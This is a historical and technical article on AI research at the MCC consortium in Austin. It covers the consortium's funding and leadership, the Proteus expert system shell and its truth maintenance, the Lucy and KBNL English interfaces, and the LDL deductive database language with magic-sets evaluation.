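# Artificial Intelligence and Knowledge-Based Systems Research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation

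## How MCC organised its AI research and who led it

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research consortium in Austin, Texas, owned by American computer and electronics companies. It was chartered in August 1982, began research in late 1983 and lasted until 2000, when its board voted to dissolve it. The companies set it up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government-sponsored attempt to build computers that could reason, learn and understand human language. Artificial intelligence was therefore part of MCC's plan from the start, along with chip packaging, chip design and software engineering.

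William Norris, the founder of Control Data, came up with the idea for MCC. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, he used the Japanese threat to bring together ten companies that were very reluctant to share information. By 1985 MCC had twenty owners, including Boeing, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, Lockheed, Motorola, NCR and 3M, as the US Office of Technology Assessment recorded in *Information Technology R&D* (1985). IBM did not join. Congress loosened antitrust law for such ventures in 1984, and more than 200 other consortia had followed by 1994, according to the IC2 Institute's page on *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, David Gibson and Everett Rogers's study of MCC published that year. MCC's first chief executive was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency.

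Most of MCC's AI research concerned knowledge-based systems. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules written in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. A rule links a condition to a conclusion or an action, such as "if the pump is running and no water flows, then suspect a blocked inlet". An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, mostly written as rules, to a narrow task such as diagnosing faults in pumps. An expert system shell is a tool for building such programs; it provides the reasoning software, and the user adds the specialist knowledge. An ontology is an explicit vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. For example, it can tell a program that a pump is a kind of machine and that an inlet is part of a pump.

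MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write common-sense knowledge into one large knowledge base. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* reported that Cyc held two million rules after ten years and that MCC was about to set up a separate company to sell Cyc applications.

### What the shareholder companies paid and received

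To join MCC, a firm paid a one-time fee, at first $500,000, for a share in the corporation, and then paid separately to subscribe to the research programs it wanted. In the early years a subscription could cost up to $1 million a year, and the firm had to commit for three to ten years.

Stephen Lundstrom, a consultant who also taught at Stanford, described the terms for shareholder companies in *An overview of MCC and its Research*, a set of slides from about 1990. Each company held one share and one seat on the board. It split the cost of a program with the other subscribers and supplied at least one researcher, who either worked at MCC or acted as a liaison. In return it got a paid-up licence to use the program's results. It had only general knowledge of the programs it did not fund, through a technical advisory board. A company that funded only database research therefore had no licence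 to the expert system tool that MCC's AI researchers were building.

Other firms could join as associates for $25,000 a year. At first this gave them only limited information about the research, but from 1988 they could also subscribe to programs. MCC made the change partly to raise money. When the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* appeared in 1992, MCC had 21 shareholder companies, 35 associates and a budget of about $55 million a year. A few years later, according to Texas Monthly, revenue had fallen to about $40 million from a peak of $70 million, and nearly 40 percent of the budget came from government, which had contributed nothing in the early years.

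### Which program each system came from

MCC started with four programs. The longest, Advanced Computer Architecture, was planned to run for ten years and covered artificial intelligence, database management, the human interface and parallel processing. Each of these subjects soon became a separate program, and the Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* listed them separately in November 1986.

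| Program | Goal | Results by November 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | New ways to represent human knowledge, and tools to apply expertise to many tasks | Proteus, an expert system builder, delivered in August 1985 |
| Database | Support for large, complex, shared knowledge bases; a fast machine for data and knowledge | Database machine entering prototype development |
| Human interface | Systems that people learn faster and that experts use more efficiently | Knowledge base editors and graphics technology delivered; "Lingo", a natural language system, in development |
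| Parallel processing | Much higher computing performance | Reports on concepts; no software or hardware yet |

The division between programs determines which one gets credit for each system. The artificial intelligence program produced Proteus, the database program produced LDL, a logic language for databases, and the human interface program produced MCC's first English interface. All three worked on knowledge bases, so they were divided more by budget and management than by subject. The AI program was also early by MCC's standards. The software technology program had started a year late and had not yet delivered anything to its ten subscribers.

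By about 1990 MCC had regrouped this work under the name Advanced Computing Technology. Lundstrom put three efforts in its AI Lab: Cyc; Reasoning Architectures, which built expert system shells; and Knowledge Based Natural Language, which wanted computers to handle unrestricted English. Work on English had thus moved into the AI Lab, while the Human Interface Lab concentrated on tools for designing interfaces. LDL belonged to a separate Deductive Computing group. Carnot, a later project on connecting incompatible databases, ran until 1994.

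### Woody Bledsoe, 1984 to 1987

The first head of AI at MCC was Woodrow Wilson "Woody" Bledsoe, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin. Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines (1996), in *Woody Bledsoe*, counted him among the founders of AI for his early work on pattern recognition and automated reasoning. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1953, worked on weapons systems analysis at Sandia, and left in 1960 to start Panoramic Research, a small company funded mostly by contracts from the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

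His best-known project there was a face recognition system, built in 1964 and 1965. Computers of the day were bad at locating facial features, so an operator marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes on each photograph, at about 40 pictures an hour. The computer calculated 20 distances from those points, corrected them for the tilt and rotation of the head, and searched its records for the closest match. Bledsoe's later theorem provers also used human input, according to UT Austin's *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*.

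A theorem prover is a program that looks for proofs of mathematical statements by working out what follows from a set of assumptions. An expert system does something similar with its knowledge base. In both cases a great many things follow but few are useful, so the program needs some guidance about where to look. Bledsoe therefore came to MCC with long experience of the reasoning half of a knowledge-based system. Representing everyday or commercial knowledge was a separate problem that mathematics does not pose.

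Inman invited Bledsoe to become vice president for artificial intelligence, and Bledsoe accepted in early 1984, taking leave from the university, according to UT Austin News' *That Time a UT Professor and AI Pioneer Wound Up on the Unabomber's List*. Universities feared that MCC would take their senior staff, especially in AI. Inman told the press that spring that he had a standing rule against recruiting from faculties, and that professors who approached MCC first had to tell their superiors they meant to leave. His invitation to Bledsoe seems at odds with that rule, and in practice the AI program drew heavily on universities. Bledsoe's recruits included Lenat, who came from Stanford in 1984, and Robert Boyer, a specialist in theorem proving.

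In 1985 Bledsoe was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In his presidential address he described a daydream he had had 25 years before, of a computer with "eyes and ears and arms and legs" as well as a brain. He said he had decided then to quit his job and spend the rest of his life helping to make such a machine. He was appealing to a long-range ambition that he believed many of his listeners shared. That year his own program delivered Proteus, a much more modest tool that engineers at the shareholder companies could use.

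Bledsoe returned to the university in 1987, to a chair in computing science. Inman had already left MCC. In 1986 he had announced that he would step down at the end of the year because the job of getting MCC running was largely complete, The Christian Science Monitor's *Moving US technology out of laboratories to the marketplace* reported. The next chief executive, Grant Dove, came from Texas Instruments and shortened the timetables of many projects. Bledsoe's successor would have to justify the AI work to the companies more often than Bledsoe had.

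### Elaine Rich, 1985 to 1993

Elaine Rich became director of the AI Lab in 1988. Neither UT Austin News's account of Bledsoe nor Rich's biography on InformIT, her publisher's site, says who ran the group in the months between their tenures.

Rich worked on user modelling, which means giving a program a description of its user so that it can adapt to that person. For her 1979 doctorate at Carnegie Mellon she built Grundy, a program that recommended novels. As Rich describes it, a new user typed a few words of self-description, which called up one or more stereotypes, each a model of a group of people with common interests. Grundy combined these into a first guess about the user, compared that guess with its descriptions of books, and proposed the best match, with reasons the user might like it. If the user disliked the suggestion, Grundy asked why, then adjusted both its model of the user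 and the stereotypes.

Someone had to write each of Grundy's book descriptions by hand. Rich contrasts this with the collaborative filtering that online shops adopted later, which recommends books using only the purchase records of thousands of other customers. Grundy needed far less data and could explain its choices, but required a good deal of manual work. MCC's knowledge-based projects involved the same trade-off on a larger scale.

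Rich taught at the University of Texas from 1979, published a widely used AI textbook in 1983 and moved to MCC in 1985. She started as a member of the technical staff, became associate director of the Human Interface Lab and worked on the natural language project before taking over the AI Lab. The work on English also moved from the human interface program to AI.

Much of Rich's job as director was raising money, which meant winning and keeping shareholder companies' support for each project. She also had to set the research agenda and see that results reached the companies. Her lab's annual budget was between $1 million and $3 million, roughly 2 to 5 percent of MCC's budget of about $55 million. That was a small share for a subject that was much of the reason for founding the consortium. She left MCC in 1993 and returned to the university in 1998.

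### Getting results into the companies

MCC's founders expected technology transfer, the movement of research results into the companies that had paid for them, to be their hardest problem. They planned for the shareholder companies to lend MCC researchers for a few years, who would then take the results back to their companies. Only about a quarter of the staff was to come from outside. By 1984, when MCC had hired more than 173 professionals, the Office of Technology Assessment found that just 40 percent had come from shareholder companies, and it warned that MCC would need some other way of transferring its results. Inman later told Texas Monthly that MCC had hired 90 percent of its researchers from outside because the companies offered the people they could spare. His figure, recalled years afterwards, conflicts with the earlier one, but by either count the plan had failed before the research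 was properly under way. The National Academies also concluded that the large number of outsiders appeared to have hindered transfer.

MCC then had to rely on reports in place of returning employees, and the reports mostly went unread. Gibson gave Texas Monthly the example of an employee at a shareholder company who read one, wanted to talk to the researchers, and could not get the money for a two-day trip from Dallas to Austin. Visits did not always help either. Laszlo Belady, who ran the software program, said that companies tended to send researchers to review MCC's work when they should have sent development engineers, and that the researchers saw MCC as a rival for their own budgets. The companies were also competitors, wary of describing their real problems in front of one another. NCR was an exception and regularly sent visiting scientists to look for technology it could use.

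Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989), in *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, attributed part of the trouble to a difference in values between a consortium and its members. Comments from both sides fit this view. Jerry Werner, who handled transfer for the chip design program, said that good researchers like to pursue what interests them. Leonard Weisberg of Honeywell complained that nobody at MCC could say what they would have finished by the end of the year. Honeywell spent more than $16 million in the early years and, in Weisberg's view, got nothing for it, though he allowed that MCC had hit "a couple of singles, and maybe even a double". The $16 million was for MCC as a whole, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. Companies were acting on such judgements, and in January 1987 Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal announced that they would leave at the end of that year (Los Angeles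 Times, *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium*, 1987).

None of MCC's shareholder companies ever adopted LISP, the usual programming language of AI research, so their engineers could not easily use even MCC's good tools. MCC itself was reportedly the largest single customer of the two firms that made computers specially for LISP, and between 1985 and 1988 its chip design program used the language in 70 percent of its software.

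When no shareholder company would pay to turn a result into a product, Dove sometimes let the researchers form a company of their own. Katherine Hammer left in 1990 with software that moved data between incompatible databases, which none of her sponsors had wanted to bring to market. Her firm, Evolutionary Technologies, made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales and twice that in its second. Those sales count against the idea that MCC's research was simply no good, since at least in this case the sponsors had passed over something that other customers would pay for.

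By about 1990, MCC's neural network program had grown to the same rank as the Human Interface Lab. A neural network learns from examples instead of hand-written rules, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Many corporate clients later used the program's software, which was especially good at reading handwritten characters. One spin-off, Pavilion Technologies, set out in January 1992 to sell Process Insights, a program for controlling industrial processes.

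Dove's successor, Craig Fields, pushed spin-offs much harder and in September 1992 created a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to license and commercialise research. The shareholder companies had joined MCC to receive technology themselves, and they objected that the subsidiary was drawing good people and management attention away from the projects they were paying for. Fields resigned in March 1994. His successor, John McRary, soon dissolved MCC Ventures and proposed returning to the founders' plan of borrowing staff from the shareholder companies.

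## Proteus and the English interfaces

Proteus, the 1985 expert system shell, was the first thing the AI program delivered to the shareholder companies. Russinoff (1989), in *Proteus*, described it as a hybrid tool written in Common Lisp. It combined frames, two kinds of rules and a truth maintenance system, so an engineer could choose the form that suited each piece of knowledge.

### Frames and rules

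A frame is a record that describes a thing or class with named slots and inherits values from more general classes. A frame for pumps might have slots for the inlet, the motor and the normal flow rate. The frame for a particular pump, such as pump 7, then contains only what is specific to that pump and inherits the rest. Frames are awkward for a fact like "tank 2 supplies boiler 4 through pump 7", which is equally about three things. Proteus therefore also let engineers state facts using their own predicates, which are relations among any number of things.

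A backward rule works from a goal to its conditions. If a user asks whether the inlet of pump 7 is blocked, the program looks for rules whose conclusion is that it is blocked and tries to establish each rule's conditions, sometimes by using other rules. A forward rule works from new data to conclusions. When a gauge reading of zero arrives, for example, a forward rule can immediately record that no water is flowing.

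In Proteus, an engineer could write the same piece of knowledge as a forward rule or a backward rule. Forward rules run whether or not anyone needs the answer, while backward rules run only when someone asks. An alarm is better written as a forward rule, since nobody can be relied on to ask at the right moment, while a rule for estimating the cost of a repair is better written as a backward one.

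*ROI for DAI* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1990), a summary of MCC's work on cooperating expert systems, describes how Proteus ran its rules. Proteus used techniques from the Warren Abstract Machine, a design for executing logic programs quickly. It also built the frame system into unification, the procedure that matches the variables in a rule to actual things. A rule about "any pump" could thus match only members of the class of pumps, without the engineer having to write that as a separate condition.

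### How Proteus withdrew a belief

Russinoff called truth maintenance a central feature of Proteus. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief and revises beliefs when those reasons change. This supported nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can force a program to withdraw an earlier conclusion. In the mathematics that Bledsoe's theorem provers worked on, a new assumption never invalidates an old proof. But an engineer diagnosing a fault has to assume that most things are normal, and some of those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

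Jon Doyle had worked out the basic method at MIT in the 1970s. Each belief has one or more justifications, and a justification can list beliefs that the program must hold and beliefs that it must not hold. A belief stands as long as at least one of its justifications is satisfied. A default belief is one that depends on the program not holding some other belief. For example, the program believes that a gauge works as long as it does not believe that the gauge is faulty.

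In an invented example, pump 7 is running and its gauge reads zero. The program infers that no water is flowing, and therefore that the inlet is blocked. Then an operator reports seeing water come out of the pump. The program's beliefs change as follows.

| Belief | Recorded support | After the operator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 7 is running | Observation | Kept |
| The gauge reads zero | Observation | Kept |
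| The gauge works | Default: no belief that it is faulty | Withdrawn |
| No water is flowing | The gauge reads zero, and it works | Withdrawn |
| The inlet is blocked | The pump is running, and no water is flowing | Withdrawn |
| Water is flowing | The operator's report | Added |
| The gauge is faulty | The contradiction about the flow | Added |

The report contradicts the belief that no water is flowing. The program traces the recorded support back from the contradiction until it reaches a default, here the belief that the gauge works. It then adds the belief that the gauge is faulty, so the default and everything that depended on it lose their support. The program keeps the belief that the pump is running because it depends on nothing that changed.

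If the operator turns out to have been looking at the wrong pump, the belief that the gauge is faulty loses its support. The program then restores the belief that the inlet is blocked, without repeating the reasoning that led to it. The same records let an expert system explain such a belief by listing the facts and rules behind it.

### Choosing which assumption to give up

A contradiction often depends on more than one default. The conclusion about the flow might also depend on the assumption that the gauge is labeled with the right pump. The operator's report then shows that one of the two assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

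The simplest way to recover from a contradiction is chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice first, even if that choice was unrelated to the contradiction. Doyle's method, dependency-directed backtracking, considers only the assumptions that led to the contradiction, but it does not use knowledge about pumps or gauges to choose among them. A 1987 revision of Doyle's algorithm let the reasoning program guide the choice with knowledge of the domain. For example, an engineer could specify that gauges fail much more often than labels are wrong, and the program would first reconsider the assumption that the gauge works.

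The revision was part of a tool for developing expert systems, very probably Proteus, which had a mechanism for resolving contradictions. The author was very probably Charles Petrie. Petrie returned to the same problem in *Context Maintenance* (1991), where he argued that the usual applications of truth maintenance could not properly represent a search in which a program initially prefers some paths but may later have good reason to switch. His system REDUX tracked whether the reasons for choosing or rejecting each option were still valid, which he thought especially useful for plans with contingencies.

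A justification-based system like the one in Proteus works with one set of assumptions at a time. To find out what would follow if the label were wrong, the program has to assume that it is and revise its beliefs. *An Assumption Based TMS*, Johan de Kleer's paper on a rival design, described a program that records which assumptions each conclusion needs, so it can compare several possibilities at once.

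### NCR's chip design adviser

The best-documented use of Proteus was at NCR. Steele (1987), in *An Expert System Application in Semicustom VLSI Design*, described a prototype that NCR's microelectronics division was writing in Proteus on a computer built for LISP. The prototype gave advice on chips designed for one particular application from standard circuit blocks. It read a netlist, a list of a chip's components and their connections, and commented on the design's performance, ease of manufacture and testing, and overall quality. NCR's engineers had been doing much of this review by hand.

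About two years after MCC delivered the tool, NCR, an MCC shareholder, was selling a product built on it called Design Advisor. It was the first commercial product based on MCC technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NCR Selling First Software Developed by Consortium*. At launch, James Van Tassel, who ran the division, forecast that it would cut the cost of developing a chip by about 20 percent, though analysts pointed out that many other companies already had similar programs. Tech Monitor's *NCR picks up chip design proving program from MCO* reported that NCR at first sold it as a remote service at $4,000 per design and hoped to have a version for Unix workstations the following year. The remote service meant customers didn't have to buy a LISP machine.

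NCR's engineers had to do a lot of work to make Proteus usable. Two of them, Winchell and Steele, wrote in a 1988 patent application, *Method for providing an improved human user interface*, that a person needed to know both LISP and Proteus to use the system effectively. Chip designers were specialists who usually knew neither. The advice was often cryptic and the analysis was slow, and anyone who interrupted the analysis lost all the advice it had produced.

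Winchell and Steele's interface kept the interim results and let the designer choose between a summary, a brief version and a full explanation in English. It could also show the advice beside the circuit diagram. In one example, the program warned of three places where the circuit derived a clock signal instead of taking it directly from the master clock, and identified the blocks. Designers could overrule advice they disagreed with and record the reason. This account fits the trouble that other shareholder companies had with MCC's LISP software, though inventors have an incentive to dwell on the faults of whatever they are improving.

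MCC continued to use Proteus as the basis for RAD, a later tool for connecting several expert systems. Huhns and Bridgeland grouped Proteus with commercial shells such as KEE and ART, and thought they were all best suited to a single application built on one expert's knowledge.

### Lucy and the number of readings in a sentence

NCR had added menus for designers who didn't know LISP. MCC's human interface program was trying to let people type ordinary English, and its prototype, Lucy, was an English front end for knowledge-based systems. Rich, Barnett and colleagues wanted companies to be able to attach Lucy to many different programs, but when they wrote *Ambiguity Procrastination* (1987), they had attached it to only one, a help system for a statistics program.

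In their 1988 paper *Canonical Representation in NLP System Design*, Wittenburg and Barnett said that the "Lingo group" had built Lucy. The press had listed a natural language system called "Lingo" among MCC's projects in 1986, so that system was probably this group's work, listed under the project's name.

The main obstacle was ambiguity. "I saw the man on a hill" has two readings, because "on a hill" can describe where the seeing happened or identify the man. Adding "with a telescope" makes five. If "on a hill" modifies "man", "with a telescope" can modify "saw", "man" or "hill". If "on a hill" modifies "saw", "with a telescope" can modify "saw" or "hill" but not "man", because these attachments cannot cross in English. A third phrase, such as "in the morning", raises the total to 14, and a fourth raises it to 42. A verb and its object followed by *n* such phrases have (2*n* + 2)! / ((*n*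 + 1)! (*n* + 2)!) possible combinations of attachments.

Most of these readings are absurd, but a program cannot identify them from grammar alone. Other ambiguities multiply the total further. Wittenburg and Barnett cited an ordinary 22-word business sentence about allocating costs to products, for which an earlier program had found 958 grammatical analyses.

Lucy handled a sentence in stages, as most such systems did. A parser worked out the grammar, a second component worked out the meaning, and a third related the sentence to the rest of the conversation. In a simple version of this design, the parser passes on every grammatical analysis, and the second component might have to interpret them all to find the one that makes sense. Wittenburg and Barnett gave the example of a sentence with two three-way ambiguities and one two-way ambiguity, which has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses.

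### Ambiguity procrastination

Rich and her colleagues' remedy, which they called ambiguity procrastination, was for the program to ignore an ambiguity until it had the knowledge to resolve it. This was meant to reduce the number of alternatives the program had to search and to stop it asserting things it would later have to retract. In that respect Lucy was the opposite of Proteus, which made assumptions freely and kept the records it needed to undo them.

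To delay choosing between readings, the program needs to represent several of them as one. Lucy's designers built a different structure for each kind of ambiguity. The simplest was for strings of nouns. In "I compute the mean price data", the words "mean price data" could mean data about the mean price or the mean of some price data. Lucy's parser always produced the same nested list of modifiers, which later components treated as representing every possible grouping.

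The second component translated the sentence into the terms of the statistics program's knowledge base in two steps. It first listed the things the sentence mentioned and the grammatical relations between them, still using English words. Then it looked up each word and collected the word's constraints on the meaning. "Compute" required a person who does the computing and a result that can be computed. "Mean" had two senses in this knowledge base, a mathematical quantity and the procedure that calculates it. Only the quantity can be computed, so the component chose that sense. Lucy inferred that the user was computing a mean from price data, even though "data" is grammatically the main noun of the phrase.

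The parser attached phrases such as "on a hill" as high in the sentence as possible and noted everything each phrase might modify. Rich and colleagues used a similar device for sentences such as "Every command computes a function", which can mean that each command has its own function or that all of them share one. Lucy could record that the function depends on the command, or omit the link to leave the question open. In practice it filled in a default reading.

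The method failed on idioms. In "The system looks up the word for the user", "look up" can be one verb meaning "search for", or "up the word" can be the direction in which the system looks. Lucy had to separate these readings before it had the knowledge to choose between them, because each later step only added to the meaning of the sentence. Rich and her colleagues used "kick the bucket", which involves no kicking and no bucket, to show that the meaning of an idiom is not the sum of the meanings of its words.

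They also admitted that the program often had to branch anyway when it worked out the meaning of the sentence. One improvement they proposed was to give words vaguer definitions, so that the program would have fewer alternatives to try. "Mean", for example, could stand for some kind of averaging, and the verb would supply the rest.

### Criticism from inside the project

Wittenburg and Barnett had both helped build Lucy, and after two years they doubted that the approach was worthwhile. They thought it had generally succeeded in reducing search. The parser usually produced one analysis, and the next component usually ruled out most of the readings when it considered them. A grammar that yields one analysis is also much easier to debug than one that yields hundreds. In the worst case, however, knowledge of the subject could not rule out readings quickly, and the program had to consider just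 as many of them later.

The first drawback was in the grammar. To make sure that "John looked up the mountain" had only one analysis, the team always treated "up the mountain" as a phrase of direction and left the other reading for later. But the grammar still had to accept "John looked it up", so the team listed "look" as a verb that takes a direct object, although only "look up" takes one. Similarly, "John caught up" required an entry for "caught" as a verb that needs no object. Such entries served only to eliminate alternative analyses, and they would make it harder to add new words, to use the grammar for writing English as well as reading it, or to relate it to the grammar of another language.

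The other main drawback was that the components were no longer independent. The part of Lucy that dealt with meaning now had to attach the phrases, so it needed the grammatical rule against crossing links. It also needed access to the verb the user had typed, because "to" marks the recipient in "I sent it to John" and "for" does not in "I sent it for John", but "for" does mark the recipient with "buy". This removed much of the advantage of working in stages, which had been done mainly to keep the components separate.

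Lucy could not delay attaching some phrases, because it checked that a verb and its object made sense together before it attached the phrases that followed. In "drink a bottle of beer", it would treat the bottle as a piece of glass, which is not drinkable, and reject the sentence before processing "of beer". Listing "bottle" as a liquid too would fix this, but would make "I found a bottle on the beach" ambiguous. Wittenburg and Barnett thought the best solution was to treat "of" separately from other prepositions and attach it earlier, which complicated the program again.

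They concluded that a fully general system would have to work on grammar and meaning together. Delaying a choice worked well when little else in the sentence depended on it, as with most strings of nouns, and they allowed that the method might still be worthwhile in a system with a narrow purpose. Their evidence came from one system, as they acknowledged, and someone else might have applied the method better. But they had built Lucy themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults, and their examples show in detail how each problem arises.

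### KBNL

MCC's later language system, KBNL (Knowledge Based Natural Language), was also meant to keep linguistic knowledge separate from world knowledge. *Knowledge and natural language processing* (1990) presented this clean separation as part of what made the system novel. Linguistic knowledge includes the fact that "buy" marks a recipient with "for" and "send" marks one with "to", while world knowledge includes the facts that people send letters and that beer is a liquid. Keeping the two separate lets a system, in principle, use the same world knowledge with a different language. The paper listed machine translation, text retrieval and intelligent interfaces as applications of KBNL.

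KBNL also used its knowledge base to help people add new words, which was slow in any system that needed a hand-written entry for each one. If the knowledge base already described computing as a process that a person carries out and that has a result, someone adding the verb "calculate" could point to that process. The program could then infer what sort of subject and object to expect. This would save effort on the dictionary, but somebody still had to describe the process first.

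Programs now mostly handle English with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. These models still have to work out who has the telescope, but they do it with what they learned from the text. Lucy's and KBNL's designers were right that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to understand English, but people did not have to write that knowledge down as definitions, rules and lists of facts.

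## LDL, a logic language for databases

LDL, the Logic Data Language, was also based on hand-written rules. Researchers in MCC's separate database program designed it for applying rules to large collections of stored facts. LDL is a language for deductive databases, which store rules as well as facts and answer queries with what follows from both.

In *LDL*, Tsur and Zaniolo (1986) wanted to combine relational databases with logic programming because neither was sufficient alone. A relational database keeps facts in tables. The user specifies what data to find, and the system finds an efficient way to get it from disk. It can find grandparents by matching a table of parents against itself once, and great-grandparents by matching it twice. Finding all ancestors takes an unknown number of matches, which the query languages of the time could not express. Programmers had to write such tasks in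 an ordinary programming language with embedded database queries, and the two languages worked poorly together.

Prolog, the main logic programming language, can define ancestors in two rules:

```
ancestor(X,Y) if parent(X,Y)
ancestor(X,Y) if parent(X,Z) and ancestor(Z,Y)
```

The capital letters are variables, and ancestor(X,Y) means that X is an ancestor of Y. The second rule is recursive, meaning that it uses the relation it defines. Prolog tries rules in the order in which they appear and works through each rule's conditions from left to right, so a bad order can make a program slow or stop it from ever finishing. If the recursive rule comes first, Prolog still finishes as long as the parent facts contain no loops, although Tsur and Zaniolo thought it would run forever. But if the programmer swaps the two conditions in the recursive rule, Prolog never stops, because each time it uses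 the rule it has to start another search for ancestors before it can check the other condition.

Prolog was also poor at handling data on disk. A database saves time by processing whole sets of rows and reordering its operations to read as little from disk as possible. *A Survey of Research on Deductive Database Systems*, by Ramakrishnan and Ullman, explains that Prolog can do little of this because it retrieves one fact at a time. Other groups had connected Prolog to an existing database, but the two still worked in different ways. Tsur and Zaniolo kept Prolog's style of rule, dropped the fixed order, and had the system determine how to run the program.

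### From rules to database operations

Suppose a database contains six parent facts about two unrelated families. In one, Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cal's and Cal is Dee's. In the other, Eve is Fay's parent, Fay is Gus's and Gus is Hal's.

LDL's compiler translated rules into operations on tables. The most important was the join, which combines rows from two tables when they share a value. The first ancestor rule copies the parent table. The recursive rule joins the parent table to the ancestor table wherever the two agree on Z, and keeps X and Y. If P is the parent table and Aₙ is the ancestor table after *n* rounds, then

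A₀ = ∅ and Aₙ₊₁ = P ∪ π(P ⋈ Aₙ),

where ⋈ is the join, π keeps only the columns X and Y, and ∪ merges two tables. The program repeats this until a round adds nothing new. Eight people can form at most 64 pairs, so it has to stop, even if the facts contain a loop.

This is bottom-up evaluation, which works from the facts towards the query, as a forward rule did in Proteus. Prolog works top-down, like a backward rule. The first round finds the six parent pairs, the second finds four grandparent pairs, and the third finds that Ann is an ancestor of Dee and Eve of Hal, for a total of 12 pairs. To avoid repeating work, LDL joined the parent table only to the pairs that were new in the previous round, since any further pair had to be derived from one of them.

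An overview of LDL in Database Engineering Bulletin's *Special Issue on Databases and Logic* (1987) described how the system planned queries. It compiled each form of query in advance, such as "whose ancestor is this person?", and filled in the name later. An optimizer then compared different join orders and estimated how much work each would take. It assigned an infinite estimate to any plan that might produce infinitely many results. When a rule had too many conditions for an exhaustive search, the optimizer could sample the possible orders at random. Its designers cared more about avoiding terrible plans than about finding the best one.

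### Magic sets

To answer "whose ancestor is Ann?", plain bottom-up evaluation derives all 12 pairs and then discards nine of them. Six of the nine concern Eve's family, which a top-down search would never have looked at. The magic-sets method rewrites the rules so that bottom-up evaluation also ignores irrelevant facts. Ramamohanarao and Harland (1994), in *An Introduction to Deductive Database Languages and Systems*, gave a simple recipe for it, which turns the ancestor rules into these:

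```
magic(ann)
magic(Z) if magic(X) and parent(X,Z)
ancestor(X,Y) if magic(X) and parent(X,Y)
ancestor(X,Y) if magic(X) and parent(X,Z) and ancestor(Z,Y)
```

The magic set lists the people whose descendants the program must find. It starts with Ann. To find Ann's descendants the program needs Bob's, so the second rule adds Bob, and then Cal and Dee in the same way. The last two rules are the original ones with an extra condition limiting them to people in the set. Once the set is complete, the program derives half as many pairs as before.

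| Round | Original rules | Rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann–Bob, Bob–Cal, Cal–Dee, Eve–Fay, Fay–Gus, Gus–Hal | Ann–Bob, Bob–Cal, Cal–Dee |
| 2 | Ann–Cal, Bob–Dee, Eve–Gus, Fay–Hal | Ann–Cal, Bob–Dee |
| 3 | Ann–Dee, Eve–Hal | Ann–Dee |
| Total | 12 pairs | 6 pairs |

Three of the six pairs are answers: Ann–Bob, Ann–Cal and Ann–Dee. The saving grows with the amount of irrelevant data. If the database held a thousand other families, the rewritten rules would still derive only six pairs.

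François Bancilhon, David Maier, Yehoshua Sagiv and Jeffrey Ullman introduced the magic sets method in 1986, in *Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs*. Bancilhon, the MCC author, had written an MCC report on evaluating recursive rules the year before. Ullman worked on NAIL!, a rival system, at Stanford. Catriel Beeri and Raghu Ramakrishnan extended the method to general programs, and in 1987 they and MCC's Ravi Krishnamurthy wrote a paper on optimizing queries. Carlo Zaniolo of MCC and Domenico Saccà worked on combining magic sets with another method, called counting.

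LDL used counting for simple recursive rules on data without loops, where it was faster, and magic sets for harder cases. For the query about Ann it needed neither. The compiler could recognise that the recursive rule had an equivalent form, in which the program finds Ann's descendants and then adds their children:

```
ancestor(ann,Y) if parent(ann,Y)
ancestor(ann,Y) if ancestor(ann,Z) and parent(Z,Y)
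```

These rules derive only the three answers. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a shortcut exists, so the compiler looked for common patterns and used one of the general methods when it found none.

### Sets and updates

Tsur and Zaniolo also let a single field of a table hold a set. The LDL rule

```
descendants(X,<Y>) if ancestor(X,Y)
```

collects all the values of Y for each X, so Ann's row contains the set {Bob, Cal, Dee}. Prolog programs used lists for this purpose, but a list has an order, and LDL's designers wanted nothing in the language to depend on order. In LDL, {Bob, Cal} and {Cal, Bob} were the same set.

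This made matching harder, because a rule that looks for sets of the form {X, Y, Dee} has to try different assignments of people to X and Y. Existing methods took time that grew exponentially with the size of the set. LDL's compiler worked out the possible patterns in advance and replaced the rule with several ordinary ones. It also assumed that the database stored each set in alphabetical order, which eliminated many of the patterns.

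In LDL, order had to matter only for updates. Suppose a database lists two employees named Smith, one earning $10,000 and the other $11,000, and a rule gives both a 10 percent raise. If the program deletes the old rows first, the salaries become $11,000 and $12,100. If it inserts the new rows first, it then deletes the first Smith's new salary along with the second Smith's old one, both $11,000, and only one Smith remains. LDL therefore split such a rule into a query, which the system could run in any order, and a list of changes. When the order of the changes affected the result, the system made them in the order the programmer had written.

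### Negation and stratification

LDL treated "not" as subtraction. The rule

```
unrelated(Y) if person(Y) and not ancestor(ann,Y)
```

takes all eight people and removes Ann's three descendants, which leaves Ann herself and Eve's family. (The name is loose, since Ann is hardly unrelated to herself.) The rule works only if the program already knows all of Ann's descendants. After the first round it knows only about Bob, and would wrongly include Cal and Dee. Proteus dealt with mistakes of this kind by recording its reasons and withdrawing beliefs. LDL avoided them by finishing the ancestor table before it used "not".

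This solution generalizes to stratification, which arranges the rules in layers. The facts about parents and people are at the bottom, the ancestor rules are in the next layer, and the rule for unrelated people is above them. The program completes each layer before starting the next, and a rule may use "not" only with relations from lower layers.

In some programs, the rules can't be ordered so that each relation is computed before its negation is used. Suppose one rule makes Ann the chair of a meeting if Bob is not, and another makes Bob the chair if Ann is not. Each rule depends on the result of the other, so neither can be applied first. Either person could be the chair, and the rules don't determine which. LDL's compiler rejected any program in which a relation depended on its own negation.

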